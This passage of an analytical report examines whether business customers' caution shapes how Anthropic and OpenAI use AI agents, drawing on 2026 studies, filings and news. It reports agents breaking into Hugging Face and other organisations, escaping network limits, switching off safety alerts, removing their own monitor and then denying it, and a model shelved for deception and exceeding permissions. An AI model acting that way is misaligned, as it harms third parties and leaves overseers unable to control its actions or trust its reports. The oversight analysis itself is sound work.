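The best evidence of how people use these controls comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026. It combines whole sessions from one product, Claude Code, with data from thousands of businesses that build on Anthropic's API, whose actions the researchers could examine only one at a time.

Run length here means the time between Claude Code starting work and stopping, whether it had finished, asked a question or been interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks.

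Runs lengthened steadily between model releases and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. If people gave agents more freedom only because the models had improved, run lengths should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, and calls this gap a deployment overhang. The steady increase fits that conclusion, but it also fits other explanations, including users gradually finding harder tasks and regular improvements to the software around the model.

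More experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it run with full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a steady build-up of trust. Selection may explain some of the increase, because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Even the most experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

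Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. The researchers infer that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible for code, but the higher rate is limited evidence of careful oversight. Programmers may interrupt because they spot a danger or just because the agent is slow, and 17 per cent of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

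On the customers' interface, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Oversight was therefore lowest on the tasks with the most steps, which also use the most tokens.

Overall, the use of agents looks more cautious. About 80 per cent of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. These records support the first step of the hopeful argument. But Claude classified the actions, and when the researchers checked its work they found that it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the real share of actions with a person involved is probably below 73 per cent.

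The run-length data also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work in a conversation, so they may miss the automated overnight jobs with the least supervision. Anthropic does not separate banks or hospitals from other customers, so the study cannot show whether regulated buyers loosen their settings as quickly as others do. The study is also old for this market. A later Anthropic study, covering about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and probably few of them read every prompt for that long.

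Anthropic advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data give this advice some support, but the company would also lose income under such a rule, and a bank's compliance department might reasonably want stronger evidence than a higher rate of interruptions.

### Whether customers' limits reach training

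A coding agent sometimes stops on its own, partly because of its training. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

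This is the strongest evidence that something like a customer's approval rule exists in the weights. But Anthropic presents the habit of asking questions as a safety property that other developers should also train for, and does not say that customers asked for it. The training would make sense even if Anthropic had no regulated customers, because asking good questions makes an agent more useful, and one that guesses wrong wastes an hour of tokens.

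Anthropic's account of its own sales gives more support to the hopeful argument. According to Rijo, the company says in its prospectus that businesses choose Claude partly because the model is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. If that is true, this trained trait wins business, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep it. But a prospectus is meant to attract investors, and even if the trait helps sales, Anthropic may not have trained it in response to customer demand.

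The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) lists improving models through customer feedback as part of the growth strategy in the filing, but does not say what the feedback is about. It also says Anthropic aims for systems that carry out complex, multi-step professional work independently. Customers who want agents to finish longer jobs and customers who want them to stop more often both give feedback, but the strategy describes a product for the first group.

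Feedback from business customers also reaches the models indirectly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms rule out training on customer data by default, so if a bank's staff reject a thousand risky commands, those rejections do not automatically become training examples. Somebody has to tell the developer about the problem, and the developer has to think it worth fixing in the model. Anthropic does send engineers to work with customers and has recently set up a venture with the investment firm Blackstone and others to do more of this, IT之家 reports. But the engineers' job is to build Claude into the customer's existing systems, and for a bank that wants tighter limits, the quickest solution will usually be a new rule in the software.

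Even if developers do listen, customers disagree about how cautious an agent should be. A simple rule for when an agent should ask before acting is

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of interrupting someone. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that deleting the database table is a mistake, and that an interruption costs £1 of a programmer's time. If the bank would lose £5,000, the expected loss is £50 and the agent should ask. At a start-up with a spare copy, the loss might be £20, the expected loss is 20 pence, and the agent should carry on.

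The same model has to serve both companies. A developer could train it to be cautious enough for the bank, which would annoy the start-up, or train it to follow whatever instructions each company gives. The second choice is commercially much better, so the bank's demand for control and the start-up's demand for speed both push the developer to train for instruction-following. This makes the model easier to control, which has some safety benefit. But a model that reliably keeps to the bank's strict limits will also keep to the generous limits the developer chooses for its own research agents.

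Demand for reliability has a similar problem, because people may supervise a more reliable agent less. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could still be safer overall if mistakes fall faster than supervision does, but it does not limit autonomy.

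Cautious buyers may also have less bargaining power than their budgets suggest. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is so embedded in companies' testing pipelines and compliance systems that a change of model would not displace it. A bank that had spent a year writing administrators' rules for Claude Code would have to rewrite and reapprove them for Codex, so the work of restricting the agent makes it harder to leave. An executive quoted by Axios sees enterprises switching to cheaper models as an existential risk for AI companies. Both may be right about different customers, but if companies leave because of price, developers will work on lowering it.

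So far there is good evidence that customers' limits affect the products' settings and some evidence that customers influence training, but very little evidence that their limits influence it. Developers could quite easily provide better evidence.

The most useful test would put each new model in a sandbox with every permission prompt switched off and give it tasks where the quickest solution needs an unauthorised step, such as deleting a colleague's unfinished work. If newer models stopped to ask more often on equally difficult tasks, the caution would have to come from the model. If they asked less often while the company added new controls for administrators, that would suggest strict customers were getting their restrictions from the software alone. Anthropic already measures how often Claude Code stops to ask and could publish the figure for each release.

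To show that cautious customers had influenced a model, a change in its behaviour would still have to be linked to them, for example by release documents saying that banks or insurers had complained about a particular behaviour. If a new model finished 70 per cent of long coding tasks, down from 74 per cent for an earlier version, and the developer sold it anyway because regulated customers preferred it, the change would be hard to explain as ordinary product improvement.

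## Anthropic: business customers and heavy internal use

If cautious customers limit any developer's use of its own agents, they should limit Anthropic's. PitchBook (2026) estimated, before the company published its accounts, that businesses supplied 80 per cent of its revenue. Most customers' bills depend on use. Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum, but the others can cut their spending by using Claude less. If their caution has no effect on Anthropic's internal use of agents, it is unlikely to have much effect on a developer that depends on advertising.

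### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

According to Financial Express (2026), Anthropic expects consumption-based revenue, about 80 per cent of the total in the first half, to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future".

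In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These sales overlap with consumption-based revenue, so the two percentages cannot be added together. A bank that already keeps its records with a cloud company can buy Claude there and use that company's access controls and logs. The cloud company may therefore meet some of the bank's demands for control without Anthropic changing anything.

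Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue over the nine months, but their share is falling. The Indian Express (2026) reports that other customers' share rose from 64 per cent in the first quarter to 79 per cent in the third, although each of the top five spent a record amount in the third. On those figures, the top five together spent about $1.7 billion between January and March and $3.6 billion between July and September, or roughly $700 million each in the later quarter. The 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark spent an average of about $2.2 million over a full year, based on Sacra's total of $26.1 billion. Each of the top five therefore still matters far more to Anthropic than a typical large bank does.

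It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from regulated buyers. The accounts of the filing in The Indian Express, Financial Express and Sacra sort customers by size, payment method and sales channel, and none gives a figure for banks, insurers or hospitals. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year each with Anthropic, so regulated companies must be well represented among its customers. A breakdown by industry would still combine what a bank spends on agents for its programmers with what it spends on checking loan applications.

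### How much of the research Claude does

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Mint (2026) also reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June the company put Claude's share of the code at over 80 per cent and the growth in output at about eight times. The two growth figures use different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but the upward trend is clear.

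The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress, though. Agents may write longer programs than people do, and when code takes little effort to produce, it makes sense to write more that will be thrown away. An engineer's agent might write 45 versions of an experiment that lead to only one discovery.

Anthropic published an index in September to measure how much of its model research and development Claude does. The index rates the work by Claude's level of involvement and reports the share that reaches each level. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explains the two main levels. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. It "collaborates" if it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

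Suppose a training run slows down after a few hours. A researcher collaborates with Claude if she asks it to plot the memory use, studies the plot herself, and then tells it which function to rewrite. Claude leads the task if she asks it to find and fix the cause, then reviews the fix the next morning.

In August, Claude led 26 per cent of this research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on about 90 per cent, which presumably includes the work it led, since the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

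Anthropic notes in its September post on the index that it used its own models for the ratings. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, which would make the 26 per cent figure too high. But in Anthropic's earlier study of agents' actions, Claude often reported human involvement where there was none. The same error here would understate how much Claude leads. The increase since February is more believable than the exact level, as long as Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

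The index cannot show how much faster research goes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its percentages are shares of researchers' time, and that Claude cuts the time on the tasks it leads to zero. The other 74 per cent of the work still takes as long as before, so research speeds up by

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

If Claude also halves the time spent on the 64 per cent of work where it only collaborates, that work takes 32 per cent of the original total time. Adding the untouched 10 per cent gives 42 per cent, which makes research about 2.4 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from this less autonomous help, so limiting how often Claude leads could leave much of the acceleration in place.

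METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

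Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a 1.9-fold change in the pace of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticised the report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic a few months later.

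The models behind this acceleration were unreleased, so no outside buyers could restrict their use. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

Anthropic's own use has also grown far faster than its sales. Quarterly revenue rose about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, compared with the more than 250-fold rise in the value of internal use, which is notional because nobody pays for it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic, nearly six for every employee across the whole company.

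*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by outside researchers Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), proposes sturdier measures than ratings and polls, including the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on things such as computers rather than people. It also calls for evidence on whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people's ability to oversee research keeps pace. Anthropic's accounts offer a rough starting point for estimating the capital share. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by 329 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, while headcount rose by about 170 per cent over the year to September. Those expenses include the cost of serving customers, so they cannot show how far computers have replaced researchers.

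### Closing the loop

Research automation is also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the filing that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes the loop as one version of a model producing a faster and more capable version, which produces the next, until the company no longer needs human engineers to build a model.

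This summary of the filing comes from a critic, Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, but other accounts of the filing fit his reading. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic calls releasing increasingly capable models essential to attracting customers and growing revenue, and acknowledges that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken its competitive position.

If so, business demand may push Anthropic to automate its research faster. A bank may insist on tight permissions for the agents it uses, but it also wants a better model next year, and it can go to OpenAI or Google if they have one. Anthropic plans to stay ahead by letting Claude do more of the research. The bank's payments help fund that plan, and its permissions don't slow it.

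Anthropic has a policy that ties safeguards to the speed of its research. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*, a French article on the amended filing, reports that the company may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is progress about twice as fast as it would expect without a large contribution from AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to that but has a different baseline, because Claude was already helping with research before October 2025. The article also says Anthropic thinks large-scale automation of research could arrive as early as 2027, and that it would respond with wider monitoring of internal activity, more secure infrastructure and independent evaluations.

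Those would be real limits on internal use, but they are triggered by a judgement about research, not by customers' preferences. Anthropic also loosened the policy while its business sales were soaring. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. Nolan notes that the new policy instead promises transparency and matching rivals' safety efforts. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

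### If regulated customers halved their spending

Suppose regulated buyers did object to how Anthropic uses its own agents. Their power would depend on how much money they could withdraw, which is

loss = *R* × *s* × *h*

where *R* is annual revenue, *s* is the share that comes from regulated buyers, and *h* is the fraction of their spending they withdraw. Four times the third-quarter figure gives a run-rate of about $67.8 billion for *R*. The value of *s* is a guess. If it is 20 per cent, and these customers halve their spending, Anthropic loses about $6.8 billion a year.

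By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion in capital, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The table compares the loss with the capital raised for three values of *s*.

| Regulated buyers' share of revenue | Revenue lost in a year | Loss as a share of capital raised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.4 billion | 2.4% |
| 20% | $6.8 billion | 4.8% |
| 40% | $13.6 billion | 9.6% |

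In the middle case, the boycott would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion a quarter, which its June reserves could cover for about 19 years. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and about a month's growth at that pace would make up for the loss.

Anthropic has already warned investors about a loss of comparable size. It estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning revenue from these customers while it investigates, and expects their share to fall as enforcement improves. Mint thinks they probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers, so Anthropic has its own reasons to give up this revenue.

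The comparison with capital raised makes Anthropic look more financially secure than it is. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use Claude, so if sales fell, its costs would fall by less.

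Anthropic is also vulnerable through its share price. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and Moran puts its value on the first day at about $2 trillion. If that value moved in proportion to revenue, a 10 per cent fall in revenue would cut it by about $200 billion, more than all the capital the company had raised by June. Regulated buyers acting together could therefore get its executives' attention. Shareholders would have less influence, because the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

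Such a boycott seems unlikely to start. Regulated buyers have no common body that buys AI for them, and a bank's compliance staff examine what Claude does with the bank's records and decisions, not what it does in Anthropic's research clusters. A bank that wants tighter control can change its permission settings much more easily than it can halve its spending. If the boycott did happen, Anthropic might try to recover the lost sales by using Claude more to build a better model sooner.

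### What did slow Anthropic

Anthropic nevertheless slowed parts of its work in 2026. In July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The prospectus describes four models and sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one session, an early version of a model obtained administrator access and read a person's private information.

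A testing environment that Anthropic used with an outside partner was connected to the internet, although the instructions prohibited this. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that this pause had lasted several weeks.

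The company also delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve protection against theft of the model's weights. Dario Amodei gave more detail in an essay on 30 November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen both security and alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions). It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is probably the delay Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* assumes.

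Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, fairly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But customers could not have noticed the delay because, as the blog points out, the products on sale kept to schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September and two further models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

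### Whether customers had any part in it

Anthropic's stated reasons for both slowdowns concern its own tests, the theft of its technology and the behaviour of its models. In press accounts of the filing, customers are a reason not to slow down, because Anthropic warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

There is little sign in Anthropic's revenue that customers bought less because of the incidents. Sales grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, when Anthropic disclosed them, compared with around 144 per cent in the second. Some customers may have held back, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to disappointing models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and to a lesser extent to a dispute over data retention. He does not mention the incidents as a cause.

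Amodei offers some support for the idea that customers matter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him on how good practices spread between companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers then almost always become more interested in it. He adds, "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". Buyers' preferences could plausibly influence developers this way, but the passage names no customer or practice, and it describes pressure on Anthropic's rivals rather than on Anthropic. In the same essay, he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If that is true, much of its restraint comes from its founders' convictions rather than its customers.

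Customers could still have influenced the security work slightly. A bank that sends its records to Anthropic has good reason to care about 18,000 flaws in the company's systems, and may have asked about them privately. It would have less reason to care about protecting the weights, since a thief could copy a model without seeing any customer's data. Other pressures were stronger or more direct. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, its rival OpenAI had paused training after its own agents broke into another company, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded information about the safety and security of Anthropic's products.

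In the November essay, Anthropic voluntarily adopted the new rule that comes closest to limiting internal agents. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

The rule is also fairly mild. If Anthropic keeps finishing a new model every five or six weeks, as it did between July and October, 14 days is about a third of the time until the next one. Researchers can use the previous model for the same work while they wait, so Anthropic gives up only the difference between the two models for those two weeks.

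## OpenAI: a shift to business sales and a break-in by its own agents

OpenAI's use of agents can be compared before and after a shift to business sales, because its revenue from businesses overtook its revenue from consumers during 2026. The same comparison isn't possible for Anthropic, whose revenue came mostly from businesses throughout the period when its agents took over much of its research. If cautious business demand limits how a developer uses its own agents, OpenAI should have tightened its internal rules as its revenue shifted. It did tighten them in the same months, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

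### From ChatGPT subscribers to business customers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2026 that business customers now brought in most of the company's revenue (Perez, 2026; Reuters, 2026). Their share used to be around 30 per cent, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026).

Two of his colleagues had given figures higher than Brockman's 30 per cent. In *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026), Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer at the time, put the business share at over 40 per cent in April. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told shareholders on 14 August that the company had "entered the year at 60-40", according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. These figures are consistent if Brockman's 30 per cent refers to 2025. Perez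 gives no date for it, but Brockman also said that a year earlier the company was hardly selling to large businesses. The business share would then have been about 30 per cent in 2025, 40 per cent in January 2026, slightly more in April and over half by mid-August, months before Friar had expected it. The executives may also separate consumers from businesses differently.

None of them split the business share between pay-by-use sales through the API and company-wide subscriptions or other contracts. Outsiders cannot work out how much of OpenAI's income is pay-by-use, as they can for Anthropic, because OpenAI's filing for a share sale is still confidential. The consumer share includes subscriptions and advertising. Advertising was approaching a run rate of $1 billion in August, about 2.5 per cent of the company's total.

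Brockman said that business sales doubled in the third quarter and that total annualised revenue grew by 70 per cent. If business sales were half of revenue in June, their doubling alone would have raised the total by only 50 per cent, so consumer sales must have grown quickly too. Friar's figures for July make this plausible. Revenue rose 20 per cent that month and business revenue 32 per cent, which implies consumer growth of about 8 per cent if the two began the month equal. Three months of growth at those business and consumer rates would multiply business sales by 2.3 and total sales by 1.78.

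OpenAI (2026) said in August that it had more than two million business customers, twice as many as a year earlier. Business revenue doubled in a single quarter, so most of that growth probably came from customers spending more.

Press reports disagree about the total. Axios reported on 29 September, from unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. According to The Paypers (2026), a single source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors the figure was $50 billion and projected it would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. One way to check the two figures is to work backwards from the end of September using Friar's and Brockman's growth rates.

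| Run rate | If $50 billion is right | If $70 billion is right |
|---|---|---|
| End of June, before 70% growth | $29 billion | $41 billion |
| End of July, after 20% growth | $35 billion | $49 billion |
| Friar's figure in mid-August | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| End of September | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the second case, OpenAI would have passed Friar's August figure before the quarter began. The $50 billion is therefore much more likely to be the September level. Axios's sources may have been describing the December projection, or counting contracts that had not yet produced income.

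Executives' remarks about sales deserve some skepticism. In May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) reported that Friar had pushed back on concerns about missed internal targets. In November, Brockman called the first two quarters "pretty rough" and said OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" about coding agents, although it already sold Codex.

### The automated research intern

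In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had met the first target. By "research intern" it means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI still aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which it says would also work under human supervision.

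By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, or about $12,600 over a month of 21 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. The heaviest 5 per cent of Claude Code users on Anthropic's plan for large organisations cost their employers less than $1,500 a month. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI pays only the running costs of its own models, but an ordinary OpenAI researcher seems to use agents far more than the most enthusiastic programmers at most companies.

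The agents' total running time passed the researchers' working time only in June. By mid-August it was 3.1 times as long, or nearly 25 hours for every eight-hour day a researcher worked. That is roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night.

Between January and July, agents became better at finishing tasks of most lengths, but someone still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks grow more complex, so the tasks of a few days in its definition of an intern probably need help more often. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

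Researchers used agents mostly for coding, troubleshooting and monitoring training runs, and hardly at all for high-level planning. OpenAI also warns that overall research probably won't speed up as fast as these measures, partly because computing power is limited. Even so, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in an essay published at the same time.

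### From the break-in to the disabled monitors

During a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July 2026. According to OpenAI, the agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test. METR, which OpenAI allowed to examine its records, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

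Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then shut down the service that ran code for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On the same day, OpenAI described a separate problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model trained to work for long periods had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests had not caught these failures, so the company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests.

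The next restriction concerned Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted the run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The public release of GPT-6 Astra began two days later.

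On 20 September an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet got around the network limits and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that model, whose training already penalised this behaviour. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

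OpenAI announced this second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, including those of the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the two announcements, but OpenAI gives the network escape as the reason in its own report. Training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which must count from the escape itself, so the wider pause was probably shorter.

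On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes exceeded its permissions. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

The next incident came on 3 October, two days after the stricter regime began. An agent fixing a testing system for OpenAI's own staff had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents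 launched software with monitoring switched off. The company did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation".

The first case looks more like an instruction taken too literally than a plot. The denial in the second is harder to excuse. In pre-release tests, Astra never tried to get around a safety check that had refused it permission. Removing a monitor is a different act, but the incident suggests that such tests do not cover everything an agent may do in ordinary work.

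By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Other developers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, most involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involving an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

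### Sales during the pauses

OpenAI's business sales doubled between July and September, a quarter in which it paused some of its most advanced training for about 25 of the 92 days. A training pause takes a long time to affect customers, because the products they could buy that summer depended on training that OpenAI had already finished. Forlini also reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the first pause.

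Much of OpenAI's research continued during the pause. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while other classes received 17.2 per cent more. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that when new controls block one use of computing power, researchers will find another.

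The sales figures are more informative about the break-in, because the public heard about it. According to the argument from social media in the first section, the market disciplines a company when outsiders can see a failure and tell who was responsible. Both conditions held here, and some of the victims were the kind of organisation that buys AI. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system's database. Yet OpenAI told investors that growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, when the break-in was already notorious. Brockman cited JPMorgan Chase, a heavily regulated buyer, as one of the company's recent successes.

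None of this proves that customers didn't mind the break-in. OpenAI released a new flagship model in the same quarter and cut its prices. Friar had told shareholders that businesses were now watching the cost of each unit of intelligence, and that the newest model at that point was 54 per cent more efficient on coding tasks. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) notes that software engineers were turning to OpenAI after the price cuts. Better and cheaper products could have made up for any customers lost because of the break-in.

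The sales figures also offer weak evidence of lost sales. Business sales grew by 32 per cent in July, mostly before anyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they exactly doubled over the quarter, growth in August and September averaged about 23 per cent a month, and sales ended the quarter about 13 per cent lower than if July's pace had continued. But Brockman was speaking on a stage and "doubling" is a round number, so the difference may be only rounding. July may also have been an unusually good month.

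Large companies also take time to change suppliers. A hospital that decided in August to leave OpenAI might first have to finish a contract and rewrite software, so OpenAI might not lose the revenue until 2027. The timing can therefore rule out a rapid, large loss of business customers, but not a slow one.

### Who or what caused the pauses

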